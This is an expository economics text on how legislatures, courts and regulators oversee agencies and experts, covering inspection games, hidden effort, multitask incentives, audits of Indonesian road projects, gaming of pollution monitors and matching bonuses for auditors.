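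The legislature can move the agency's aim by 0.1 if the maximum error is 0.2, but by only 0.05 if the maximum error is 0.4. With a bias of 0.2, the legislature can therefore correct half of the disagreement with the more capable agency but only a quarter with the less capable one.

The legislature has to give an error-prone agency more leeway than a precise one, because the error-prone agency would ignore a demanding statute and aim for whatever policy it preferred. A precise agency sharply increases its risk of a penalty if it shifts policy slightly towards its own preferences. The same shift changes an error-prone agency's risk much less, because it often misses the range the statute allows anyway.

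Huber and McCarty call this the compliance effect and separate it from the direct damage that errors do. A legislature has less influence over an incapable agency's aims even when it is only amending an existing programme and expects equally large errors before and after. They conclude that standard principles of delegation fail when capacity is low, and that politicians in such systems may have little reason to undertake reforms.

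The chapter offers suggestive evidence from changes to the United States Code, the compilation of federal law. In the decade before the Civil Service Reform Act of 1883, which began to replace patronage with appointment on merit, each two-year Congress made about 240 changes on average. In the following decade the average was about 340. By 1920 the merit system covered 80 per cent of the federal workforce, and the average had passed 1,300. Huber and McCarty do not present this as proof that the reform caused the increase, and the government took on new tasks in those decades for many other reasons. Their model also assumes that politicians know as much as bureaucrats about which policies will work, so it isolates the effect of incompetence and leaves out hidden expertise.

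### Effort the overseer cannot see

Besides choosing the wrong policy, on purpose or by accident, an agency may do too little work. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson study an agency whose overseer can see only some of its effort. The overseer, such as a court or the White House review office, can block a new regulation and leave the status quo in place, but it cannot write one or change the agency's budget.

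Let x be the effort the court sees, such as compiling a record and answering objections. Let y be the effort it does not see, such as informal analysis by staff. Suppose that the quality of the regulation is

2√x + 2√y,

and that each unit of effort costs the agency 1. Both sides value quality, but only the agency counts the cost of effort. Each further unit of either kind of effort improves quality by less than the one before.

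Without oversight, the agency increases each kind of effort until the burden of a little more equals the quality it adds. This happens at x = 1 and y = 1, which gives a quality of 4. Suppose the status quo is worth 5 to the court, so it blocks any regulation it expects to be worth less.

The agency cannot influence the court by increasing y, because the court does not see y, so it keeps y at 1. The court understands the agency's incentives and correctly infers that hidden effort contributes 2 to quality. Visible effort must supply the other 3, so the agency raises x to 2.25.

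| | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Court sees only x | 2.25 | 1 | 5 | 3.25 |
| Court sees both | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 5 | 3.125 |

Oversight improves the regulation but makes the agency divide its effort badly. At x = 2.25 and y = 1, another unit of visible effort would add much less quality than another unit of hidden effort. Dividing the same 3.25 units equally would raise quality to about 5.10. Both sides would prefer this, but the agency cannot prove to the court that it has done the hidden share.

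In this example, the agency neglects hidden effort only in that it does less than the efficient amount. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson instead assume that staff time is limited, which makes each additional unit of effort harder to supply as the total grows, so the agency responds to demands for more visible work by cutting hidden work. For instance, if the total cost is (x + y)²/4, the agency still chooses 1 unit of each when nobody oversees it. A demand for 2.33 units of visible effort then makes it reduce hidden effort to 0.5. The court sees more than twice as much work, but quality rises only from 4 to 4.47.

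This result holds unless the two kinds of work strongly reinforce each other. If better records made informal analysis much more productive, demanding them could increase both. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson connect the result to two complaints about American oversight. Some critics of judicial review say it leads agencies to produce long records of lawyerly reasoning at the expense of more useful work. Critics of cost-benefit review argue that it pushes agencies towards goals that are easy to count.

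The waste can also prevent regulations that would benefit both the agency and the court. Under the court's demand, the agency produces a quality of 5 at a cost of 3.25, which leaves it a net value of 1.75. If the status quo is worth 1.8 to the agency, it will not regulate. With an equal split, it could produce a quality of 5.02 and get a net value of about 1.87, so both it and the court would be better off than under the status quo.

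### Why the agency would rather show its work

The agency here has no reason to hide its work so that it can do less. If the court could see both kinds of effort, the agency could reach a quality of 5 at a cost of 3.125 instead of 3.25. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson show that making hidden effort visible sometimes helps the agency and never harms it. They therefore favour making disclosure easier and overseers more expert, rather than simply compelling agencies to disclose more.

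The agency benefits because the court cannot commit to a tougher standard. If the status quo were worth 1 to the agency, a court that could commit and saw only x would demand a quality of 6, which the agency would be just willing to meet. If that court could also see y, it would demand about 6.83, taking the whole benefit of disclosure and again leaving the agency no better off than under the status quo.

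The result also applies only to effort. In the pollutant case, an agency that prefers 0.7 when the evidence supports 0.5 has a good reason to hide the evidence. The court in Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model knows how effort produces quality and how much the agency values the status quo, so the agency has no private facts of this kind to hide.

### When oversight helps the public

Suppose first that the problem is a slacking agency. The public and the agency both value the status quo at, say, 1.5, and the public gives no weight to the agency's effort because the agency would otherwise be idle. Without oversight, the public gets a regulation worth 4. A court that values the status quo at 5 makes the agency deliver a regulation worth 5.

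The public would gain even more from a court that was more sceptical of regulation, as long as the agency still chose to regulate. The agency will accept a demand for quality of up to about 5.41, which leaves it with a net value of 1.5. If the court demands more, the agency gives up on the regulation and the public is left with 1.5. The ideal overseer for a lazy agency is therefore much more attached to the status quo than the public is, but not so demanding that the agency gives up. Choosing such a court would be risky in practice, because one that was slightly too demanding would do far more harm than one that was slightly too lenient.

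Now suppose the problem is drift, meaning that the public agrees with the court that the status quo is worth 5, while the agency values it less and is too eager to regulate. The agency's effort now counts as a loss to the public, because it takes staff away from other useful work. The court approves a regulation with a quality of 5, but subtracting 3.25 for that effort leaves the public with a net value of only 1.75. The public would have been better off with the status quo, or even with unsupervised regulation, which would have given it 2.

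Oversight therefore helps in the drift case only when it demands so much that the agency abandons the regulation. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that either banning regulation or removing oversight would do at least as well. This conclusion assumes that the court ignores the cost of effort. A review office that considered the work diverted from other regulations would have less reason to approve a proposal that only just matched the status quo.

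### Several tasks, one of them measured

The general problem of an agent who does both measurable and unmeasurable work goes back to Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The paper begins with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression.

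In their model, a teacher does some of both kinds of work willingly, without any bonus. A bonus for test results increases the time she spends on tested skills, but if the two tasks compete for her time, it reduces the time she spends on the rest. When test scores measure her work without error, the best bonus for each extra hour on tested skills is

value of that hour − (value of an hour on other skills × hours displaced).

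Suppose an hour on tested skills is worth 10 and an hour on other skills is worth 15. If each additional hour on tested skills displaces 0.4 hours of other teaching, the best bonus is 10 − (0.4 × 15) = 4. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the same calculation gives 10 − 12 = −2, and the school should not reward test scores at all. If work on one kind of skill makes work on the other easier, the school should pay a larger bonus than the value of tested skills alone would justify.

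Holmström and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. An hour on either task tires the builder equally. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads him to spend all his time on finishing early. With a fixed fee, he still works the hours he is happy to work without extra pay, and he is willing to divide them as the owner asks. The fixed fee is therefore best even if he does not mind financial risk and the owner can measure punctuality perfectly.

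A court reviewing a regulation has a similar problem but fewer remedies. It cannot offer the agency a fixed fee or adjust a bonus, and if it approved every proposal it would lose its only influence. Its one advantage over the homeowner is that the agency itself cares about the quality of the regulation. The agency in the example therefore still puts in one unit of hidden effort, while the builder with a bonus for punctuality gives no attention to detail.

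Holmström and Milgrom also recommend separating the tasks. If one worker does the measurable work and another does the rest, the principal can give the first a strong incentive without drawing the second away from his duties. They find that she should make the two jobs differ as much as possible in how easily she can measure them, even when the workers are identical. An agency could have lawyers compile the record and leave the analysis to its scientists. Further demands from the court for paperwork would then take less time away from the science, but the court still could not see how carefully the scientists had worked.

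## Inspecting cases at random

A court that cannot see how carefully an agency's scientists worked could send someone to read their files. Such an inspection uses resources to check a single case and reveals, perhaps with error, what the state was or what the agent did. It can therefore catch an agency that sets a limit of 0.7 when the evidence supports 0.5, which no list of permitted limits can do. Inspecting every case might take as much expert labour as the agency uses, so principals usually inspect only some.

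*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the theory of these games to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s. Researchers have since applied it to tax audits, fare evasion and environmental pollution (von Stengel, *Recursive Inspection Games*, 2016).

### The inspection game

Suppose an agent who breaks a rule gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 40 if an inspector catches him. If he complies, he neither gains nor loses. An inspection costs the principal 2. A violation she misses costs her 20, while one she catches does no further harm.

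| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Principal inspects | principal −2, agent 0 | principal −2, agent −40 |
| Principal does not inspect | principal 0, agent 0 | principal −20, agent +10 |

If the principal always inspected, the agent would comply, and she would waste 2 on every case. If she then stopped inspecting, he would start to violate the rules, and she would want to inspect again. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random, each with probabilities that make the other indifferent between their two options.

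Let p be the probability of an inspection. A violation then brings the agent 10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p on average. Complying brings him zero, so he is indifferent when p = 0.2. Let q be the probability of a violation. The principal loses 2 if she inspects and 20q on average if she does not, so she is indifferent when q = 0.1. In equilibrium, she inspects a fifth of cases, he violates the rules in a tenth, and her expected loss is 2 per case.

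A higher penalty does not change how often the agent breaks the rules. If the penalty rises from 40 to 90, the principal needs to inspect only a tenth of cases to keep him indifferent between complying and violating, so she inspects less. He still violates in a tenth of cases, because that rate depends only on her own costs. The share of cases with an undetected violation rises from 8 to 9 per cent. Lower inspection costs, however, reduce violations. If an inspection cost 1 instead of 2, the agent would violate in a twentieth of cases.

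This result depends on the principal deciding case by case whether to inspect. If she can commit to inspecting 21 per cent of cases, a violation brings the agent −0.5 on average, so he always complies. Her expected loss falls from 2 to 0.42. A higher penalty also helps her then, because at 90 she could deter him by inspecting just over a tenth of cases. Game theorists call this arrangement inspector leadership, and von Stengel credits the idea to a 1966 paper by Michael Maschler.

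The promise to inspect is hard to keep once it has led the agent to comply in every case. Each inspection then costs 2 and finds nothing, so a principal under pressure to save money will be tempted to cut the programme. Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether she is inspecting 21 per cent of cases or 15.

A principal with a fixed number of inspections also has to decide when to use them. Suppose she has one inspection for two periods, the agent can see whether she has used it, and he intends to violate at most once. With the same gain and penalty as before, under von Stengel's formula she should inspect in the first period with probability 1/6 and otherwise keep the inspection for the second. If she commits to this plan, the agent complies while she still has the inspection, but he can violate safely once she has used it.

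### How accurate an inspection has to be

So far, the inspector has recognised every violation, but a principal without expertise may send one who misses some violations and mistakes some compliant agents for violators. Suppose an inspection catches half of violations and wrongly condemns a tenth of compliant agents, who lose 40, just as caught violators do.

A violation now brings the agent 10 − 25p on average, because an inspection catches him only half the time. Compliance brings him −4p on average, because an inspection may wrongly find a violation. He complies if −4p is at least 10 − 25p, so p must be at least 10/21, or about 0.48. These errors more than double the number of inspections the principal needs.

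In general, let g be the gain from an undetected violation and L the loss from being condemned. Let d be the share of violations that an inspection catches and f the share of compliant agents it wrongly condemns. The required inspection rate is

g / [(g + L)d − Lf].

No rate is high enough if this exceeds 1 or if the expression in brackets is not positive. Inspection can therefore deter violations only if

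d ≥ (g + Lf)/(g + L).

With g = 10, L = 40 and f = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.28. If the inspector catches fewer than 28 per cent of violations, the agent breaks the rules even when he expects an inspection every time.

| Violations caught | Compliant agents condemned | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.77 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.91 |
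| 20% | 10% | no rate is enough |

Higher penalties make up for some inaccuracy. At a penalty of 90, the inspector needs to catch only 19 per cent of violations. If the penalty could grow without limit, any inspector who condemned violators more often than compliant agents would be accurate enough. In practice agents have limited liability, meaning there is a limit to how heavily they can be penalised, because an official can lose his job and savings but not much more.

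No penalty encourages care if the inspector condemns careful and careless agents equally often. A lawyer can check that a toxicology file contains the right forms, but a careless agency may fill them in as neatly as a careful one. Such inspections, however frequent, give the agency no reason to read the evidence properly.

Wrongful condemnation also harms agents who obey. At an inspection rate of 0.48, a compliant agent has an almost 5 per cent chance of losing 40, an expected loss of about 1.9 per case. The principal may have to pay him more to get him to take the job.

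Errors also make commitment harder. If the principal deters every violation, she knows that every agent she condemns is innocent. She has to punish them anyway to keep the threat credible. In some earlier models of a related problem, where agents present evidence, the principal gains nothing by committing in advance to how she will respond to it. Silva (2020) shows in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* that this result relies on the evidence being perfectly accurate.

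If the principal in the example cannot commit to inspecting, she inspects only when she expects enough violations to make an inspection worthwhile. An inspection that catches half of violations saves her 10q on average, where q is the share of cases in which the agent violates, so the agent violates in a fifth of cases instead of a tenth. This calculation leaves out any harm to her from condemning innocent agents, who make up about 44 per cent of those she condemns.

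Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, study inspection errors when a violation does more damage the longer it goes undetected. A plant manager can start discharging sewage at any moment during a fixed period. The inspector can inspect once, at any moment, and a check at the end of the period reveals any discharge. Both sides choose their moment at random. If the inspection is perfect, the discharge runs undetected for an average of 37 per cent of the period. If it misses half of violations and has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, their formula gives 61 per cent. A false alarm is damaging because the manager then knows that the inspector has used her only inspection, and he starts discharging at once.

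### Inspection at the agent's request

The inspector in these games does not use what the agent knows, but the legislature in the pollutant case could, by letting the agency's claims determine which cases it checks. Economists call the problem of deciding which claims to check costly state verification. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, traces it to a 1979 paper by Robert Townsend about an investor who cannot see how much an entrepreneur's project has earned. The investor does best to check the accounts only when the entrepreneur reports a low income. The contract then resembles ordinary debt, in which the lender investigates only when the borrower cannot repay.

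Halac and Yared (2016) add inspection to the model of permitted actions in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, a working paper published in revised form in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020. They study a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may choose any action up to the threshold without inspection. If he needs to go higher, he can ask for an inspection, which reveals the state, and the principal then sets the right action for that state.

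Many real rules have this form. Division managers can spend up to a limit and must document their case if they want more. Salespeople may give discounts up to a certain percentage and need a supervisor's approval for larger ones. Germany's limit on public borrowing allows exceptions for natural disasters and unusual emergencies, but parliament must approve them together with a plan for repaying the excess.

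Let the agency's bias be 0.2, and let each inspection add 0.01 to the legislature's loss. Suppose first that the legislature grants every request for an inspection. The best threshold is then 0.1. When s = 0.05, the agency would like 0.25, but an inspection would lower its limit to 0.05, so it takes 0.1. When s = 0.5, it asks for an inspection and gets 0.5, which is much closer to the 0.7 it wants than 0.1 is. It therefore asks in every state above 0.1.

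The legislature's expected loss is 0.0003 from errors in the states below 0.1, plus 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for inspections. The total is 0.0093, compared with 0.0293 under the best cap without inspection.

Halac and Yared's rule does slightly better by discouraging requests that are not worth an inspection. When s = 0.15, the legislature loses only 0.0025 from a limit of 0.1, a quarter of the cost of inspecting. The legislature therefore announces a second cutoff at 0.2 and threatens to punish the agency if an inspection shows that the state was below this cutoff. The agency then accepts a limit of 0.1 in all states up to 0.2. The expected loss falls to 0.0087, of which 0.008 is the cost of inspections.

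In this example the agency has no real freedom below the threshold. It never wants a limit below 0.2, so it always chooses exactly 0.1 when it does not ask for an inspection. As long as an inspection costs less than b², the legislature's loss depends only on the inspection cost, not on the size of the agency's bias, so the loss would still be 0.0087 if the bias were 0.3.

These figures are for an inspection that costs 0.01 and reveals the state perfectly. A legislature without toxicologists might have to pay far more for such an inspection, or accept one that is often wrong.

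The agent can also tell the principal where to look. If only one of a hundred possible well sites has water, a principal who searches alone has to inspect about 50 sites on average, but an expert can name the right site and she can confirm it with one inspection. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to show that a principal who searches without the expert may achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible value. The same is true of a principal who always has the expert propose one option and then inspects it, because the inspection may cost more than it is worth. If consulting the expert is free, choosing the better of these two policies guarantees at least a third of the best possible value.

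### When inspection costs more

An escape clause is the best rule when inspection is cheap enough. Halac and Yared find that when inspection costs more, the principal may do better to inspect only intermediate cases.

Suppose an inspection costs 0.04. The escape clause then brings no improvement on the plain cap at 0.8, and the expected loss is 0.0293 either way. Now let the legislature permit any limit up to 0.2 without inspection, and also a limit of exactly 1. For anything in between, the agency has to ask for an inspection. It behaves as follows:

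| State | Limit | Inspection | Contribution to loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | no | 0.0053 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | s | yes | 0.0080 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | rises from 0.6 to 1 | yes | 0.0107 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1 | no | 0.0027 |

The total is 0.0267, about 9 per cent less than under the cap. An agency with mild evidence cannot pass it off as moderate, because a claim of moderate evidence triggers an inspection. It could claim severe evidence without being inspected, but the limit would then be 1, which is far stricter than even the agency wants when the evidence is mild. The legislature therefore does not need to inspect claims of severe evidence.

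Under this arrangement, the legislature has to set a higher limit than it wants in the states between 0.6 and 0.8. When s = 0.7, the agency wants 0.9, and it could get within 0.1 of that by skipping the inspection and choosing 1. To get the agency to ask for an inspection, the legislature has to promise a limit of at least 0.8, even though the inspection will show that 0.7 is right.

Such a rule requires strong commitment. If an inspection shows that s = 0.7, the legislature must still allow 0.8. If an agency asks for an inspection when s = 0.39, the legislature must punish it, even though both would prefer to set the limit at 0.39. Halac and Yared show that if the principal always sets the right action after an inspection, and revises the permitted actions when nobody has asked for one, she cannot sustain a rule that inspects only intermediate cases. An escape clause is then the best rule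 whenever inspection is worthwhile.

A lack of commitment also weakens the escape clause. In the earlier example, the inspection cost is 0.01, the threshold is 0.1, and every request is granted. If the agency does not ask, the legislature can infer that the state is below 0.1 and will want to lower the limit to 0.05. The agency expects this and asks in every state above 0.05, which leads the legislature to lower the limit again. If the agency bears none of the cost of inspections, this continues until it asks in practically every case. The expected loss is then about 0.01, still only a third of the loss under the cap alone. If the agency has to bear part of the cost, for instance by preparing documents, it asks less often.

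### Promising standards or promising inspections

A legislature may be able to keep one kind of promise but not another. Ahmadzadeh compares the two kinds in a model where a regulator sets a pollution standard for a firm. Only the firm knows how clean its technology is, but an inspection would reveal this perfectly. The firm always prefers a laxer standard, and it will shut down or leave if the standard is too strict for it.

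A regulator who can commit to her whole policy sets one standard for the cleanest firms without inspecting them, inspects firms in the middle at random, and excludes the dirtiest. If an inspection confirms a firm's report, she rewards the firm with a laxer standard than she would otherwise choose. A firm that lied cannot collect this reward, so the reward encourages honesty more efficiently than lax standards for everyone would.

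A principal who can commit to standards but not to inspections can still make her threat to inspect credible. She promises that if a firm's report calls for an inspection and she doesn't carry it out, she will set a standard so strict that the firm would refuse to operate. She would then gain nothing, so it is in her interest to inspect. She does as well as under the best scheme that inspects each type of firm either always or never, but she loses the benefit of random inspection.

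A regulator who can commit only to inspections never does better than this and sometimes does worse. After an inspection she always sets the standard she then prefers, so she cannot offer rewards. She may also have to inspect some dirty firms that she would rather exclude without paying for an inspection.

Ahmadzadeh cites the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as a regulator whose standards are more reliable than its inspections. Federal law fixes the emission standards, but enforcement funding depends on annual decisions by Congress and on the priorities of each administration. The model suggests that such a regulator has the more valuable kind of commitment, but this conclusion depends on inspections being perfect. Ahmadzadeh contrasts the model with a 1989 model by Jeffrey Banks in which an agency requests a budget, inspection is imperfect and the principal cannot commit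 to anything. In Banks's model, the agency's request reveals nothing about what it needs.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

In the inspection game, a credible increase in inspections reduces violations. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested this prediction in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with money from a national programme. The average project cost about $8,900. Local officials could steal project money by claiming to have bought more sand, rock and gravel than they had, or by billing for labour that villagers had donated.

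The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4 per cent of such projects. Olken randomly chose some villages and arranged for their officials to learn, before construction began, that auditors would certainly come. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. The advance notice was a firm promise of a kind that an inspector in the basic game cannot make.

To measure theft independently, Olken sent engineers to dig ten samples out of each finished road and estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. His team also built four short test roads to find out how much material is normally lost without theft. He compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent.

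In villages without the promised audit, 27.7 per cent of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages that expected an audit. Across several ways of analysing the data, Olken puts the reduction at about 8 percentage points. The absolute levels are less certain because they depend on the estimate of normal losses. Anyone can check the price of gravel, but measuring how much is in a road requires digging it up. Officials were reporting prices accurately even without the audits, so the reduction came from the quantities of materials and labour.

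Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. Olken attributes this partly to what the auditors could prove. They reported at least one problem in 90 per cent of the villages, but most were procedural:

- In 50 per cent of villages, the daily record of spending did not follow the rules.
- In 38 per cent, officials had not followed the procedure for choosing suppliers.
- In 17 per cent, receipts were insufficient.

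A missing receipt is suspicious but does not prove theft. If the auditors had treated every fault as a crime, they would have condemned nine villages in ten, probably including some honest ones. However, villages that the auditors scored higher for administration had less money missing. A typical difference in scores corresponded to a difference of 5.5 percentage points in missing money. The auditors' scores for the physical quality of the road showed no such relationship.

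The penalty also mattered. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, so the main threat was public embarrassment and the loss of votes. Olken's estimates imply that audits cut missing spending to about 6 per cent in villages where the head faced re-election within two years. In the basic inspection game, a higher penalty would only have led inspectors to inspect less often, but here the audits would take place whatever the penalty.

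The auditors did not check who had been hired. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road; the average for all households was 30 per cent. Officials may have replaced theft with favours that nobody was inspecting, much as an agency neglects the work a court cannot observe. Olken finds some evidence against a more innocent explanation, that officials who expected an audit hired people they trusted.

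He tested a cheaper alternative by inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent. Missing wages fell, but missing materials did not, and the effect on total missing spending was small and statistically insignificant.

### Air pollution when the monitors are off

Inspections can also fail because the agent knows when they will happen. Under the Clean Air Act, American counties must keep fine particles in the air below national limits. Many monitoring sites collect these particles on filters that staff must change and analyse by hand. Sampling every sixth day costs about 21,000 dollars a year per site, roughly half the cost of daily sampling. The EPA publishes the sampling dates for the whole following year.

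Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to study pollution on the other five days. His data covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. The satellite detected 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on sampling days than on other days, which is about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

The difference appeared only where someone had a reason to create it. Zou found none around sites that sampled every day, or around monitors that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured other hazardous pollutants, which had no legal limits to enforce. When a site closed, the difference in that area disappeared because pollution rose on the dates that would have been sampling days and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on sampling days rather than shifting them to other days.

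Responses were much larger than the average when a county was close to breaking the rules. The difference was more than 7 per cent if the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual standard, and there was no difference if pollution had been far below it.

Local governments may have helped coordinate the response. They bear part of the penalty when a county fails, including restrictions on federal highway money, and they also know the recent readings. Zou examined 6,232 public warnings about bad air in which they asked people to drive less and save energy. Local governments were about 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a sampling day.

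The inspection rate of 0.2 that deters violations in the basic game assumes that the agent cannot predict inspections. Sampling one day in six is a rate of 0.17, not far below that, but with a published calendar the agent faces certain inspection on one day and none on the next five. The EPA chose a fixed cycle because it gives a representative sample without the administrative cost of random dates, which is sound if nobody reacts to the calendar. Sampling more often also seems to help. At sites that sampled every third day, the average difference was below 0.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though Zou still found signs of gaming at some of them.

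Inspecting on random dates would not be enough if the people under inspection also operated the monitors. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States for shutdowns at suspiciously convenient times. They found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

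## Using a second source: auditors, affected parties and other experts

A principal who cannot judge an expert's work may still be able to check the expert's report against something the expert does not control, such as a rival's opinion, a later test or complaints from people affected by the expert's decision. The second source only has to be right more often than chance, as long as the expert does not know in advance what it will show.

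### A bonus for matching

Suppose a legislature wants an agency to find out whether a pollutant is dangerous, and both answers are equally likely. Finding out costs the agency c. The legislature will also receive a small university study that is right with probability q, and it promises the agency a bonus w if the agency's report agrees with the study.

An agency that does the work and reports the truth gets the bonus with probability q, so it expects wq − c. An agency that guesses agrees with the study half the time and expects w/2. The agency therefore does the work only if

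w ≥ c/(q − 1/2).

| Accuracy of the study (q) | Smallest bonus | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no bonus is enough | – |
| 0.6 | 10c | 6c |
| 0.75 | 4c | 3c |
| 0.9 | 2.5c | 2.25c |
| 1 | 2c | 2c |

The average payment exceeds c even when the study is always right, because an agency that guessed would still get the bonus half the time. At q = 0.6, guessing earns 5c on average, and the legislature has to leave an honest agency at least as well off. Fines would remove this surplus, but limited liability usually rules them out. If the legislature paid the agency 5c for a match and fined it 5c for a mismatch, guessing would earn nothing on average, and doing the work would exactly cover its cost.

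The bonus can also overcome a bias. Suppose the agency gains B whenever it reports danger, whatever the truth. It could then skip the work, always report danger and expect w/2 + B. To prevent this, the legislature has to raise the bonus to (c + B/2)/(q − 1/2). With q = 0.6 and B = 2c, the bonus doubles from 10c to 20c.

A single bonus works less well when one answer is much more common. Suppose that 80 per cent of pollutants are harmless and the study is right 90 per cent of the time. An agency that calls everything harmless matches the study in 74 per cent of cases, so the bonus has to be 6.25c and the average payment is about 5.6c. If the legislature instead pays about 2.0c for a report of "harmless" that matches the study and 5.8c for a report of "dangerous" that matches it, the average payment falls to 2.5c.

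### When a noisy signal is enough

In *Buying Opinions*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) call the principal's position "hopeless" without a second source. An expert will learn and report honestly only if payment depends on both the report and the state, and a principal with no other source cannot tie payment to the state.

*Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) examines how far a principal can motivate an expert by tying pay to a noisy signal. In one example, a firm hires a consultant to predict a product's long-term profits. The firm has to pay the consultant years before it knows those profits, so it bases the payment on early sales figures. If there are only two possible states, any informative signal is enough to make the consultant learn whatever the firm wants, as long as the firm can afford the bonus.

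With three or more states, a signal can be informative and still not help the principal learn what the expert knows. Suppose a pollutant may be harmless, moderately dangerous or highly dangerous, and a university study gives an alarming result with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 respectively. An agency that knows the danger is moderate expects an alarming result half the time. So does an agency that knows only that the pollutant is either harmless or highly dangerous, with even odds. A bonus tied to the study therefore gives both agencies the same expected payment for any given report. The legislature can't use such a bonus to learn which of the two agencies it is dealing with, although the right pollution limit may depend on the answer.

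Xia gives a general condition that avoids this problem. The probabilities of the signal's results in one state must not be a weighted combination of those in the other states. A study with three possible results, one for each state, would meet the condition if its two wrong results were always equally likely.

He also assumes that the expert cannot learn the principal's signal directly. If the agency could read the university study before reporting, it would copy the result and collect the bonus every time, and the legislature would learn nothing new.

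The principal's signal may be only a private impression, which she could misreport to avoid paying. Whitmeyer and Zhang note that principals often tie the bonus to their own later decision instead. A baseball scout, for example, gets a bonus if the player he recommended makes the team after the club's own assessment. Firms pay headhunters a share of a candidate's salary if they hire the candidate. But the bonus makes hiring more expensive, so a firm may turn down a candidate it would otherwise have hired. The expert may also earn more than under a bonus tied to the state, and the principal may be unable to make him learn everything she wants.

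### Experts who check one another

A principal may know something about a field close to the expert's. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) study a lead scientist who can judge work near her own specialty and hires experts in more distant fields. If two people have both done their work, they are more likely to reach the same answer when their tasks are closely related.

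Suppose the principal is a chemist who employs a biochemist and a toxicologist. The biochemist's findings agree with hers 75 per cent of the time, and with the toxicologist's 75 per cent of the time, but her findings agree with the toxicologist's only 62.5 per cent of the time. If she checks both experts against her own findings, the matching bonus formula gives a bonus of 4c for the biochemist and 8c for the toxicologist, with average payments of 3c and 5c. If she checks the toxicologist against the biochemist instead, the toxicologist's bonus falls to 4c, and the total average payment falls from 8c to 6c.

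Ichihashi and colleagues show that this chain is the cheapest arrangement that gives every expert a reason to work without relying on a favourable guess about what the others will do. The biochemist works because the principal's own findings are a check on him. The toxicologist knows this, so he expects an informative check too.

Paying the two experts only for agreeing with each other would be riskier. With a bonus of 4c, each expects 2c after costs if both work, but each gets the full 4c if both skip the work and write down the same answer.

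The chain has to start with something the principal knows, and the bonus rises ever faster with the distance between an expert and the person who checks him. A principal who assigns tasks openly therefore tends to choose tasks too close to her own field. As a remedy, Ichihashi and colleagues propose assigning tasks at random and in confidence. The experts usually work on widely separated questions, but occasionally two of them get nearly the same one and earn a large bonus if their answers agree. Since no expert knows when this has happened, they all have a reason to work.

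### Auditors chosen by the polluter

An auditor is another expert with his own interests. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, which they could lose for a false report.

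According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator, the plants and the auditors all agreed before the paper's experiment that audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the work cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

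The researchers and the regulator tested a reformed system in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. By lot, they placed 233 of 473 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work at an average plant.
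- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

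The last part is a bonus for matching. The colleges were a suitable second source because they had the same equipment as the auditors and never audited plants of this class, so they had no clients among those plants to protect.

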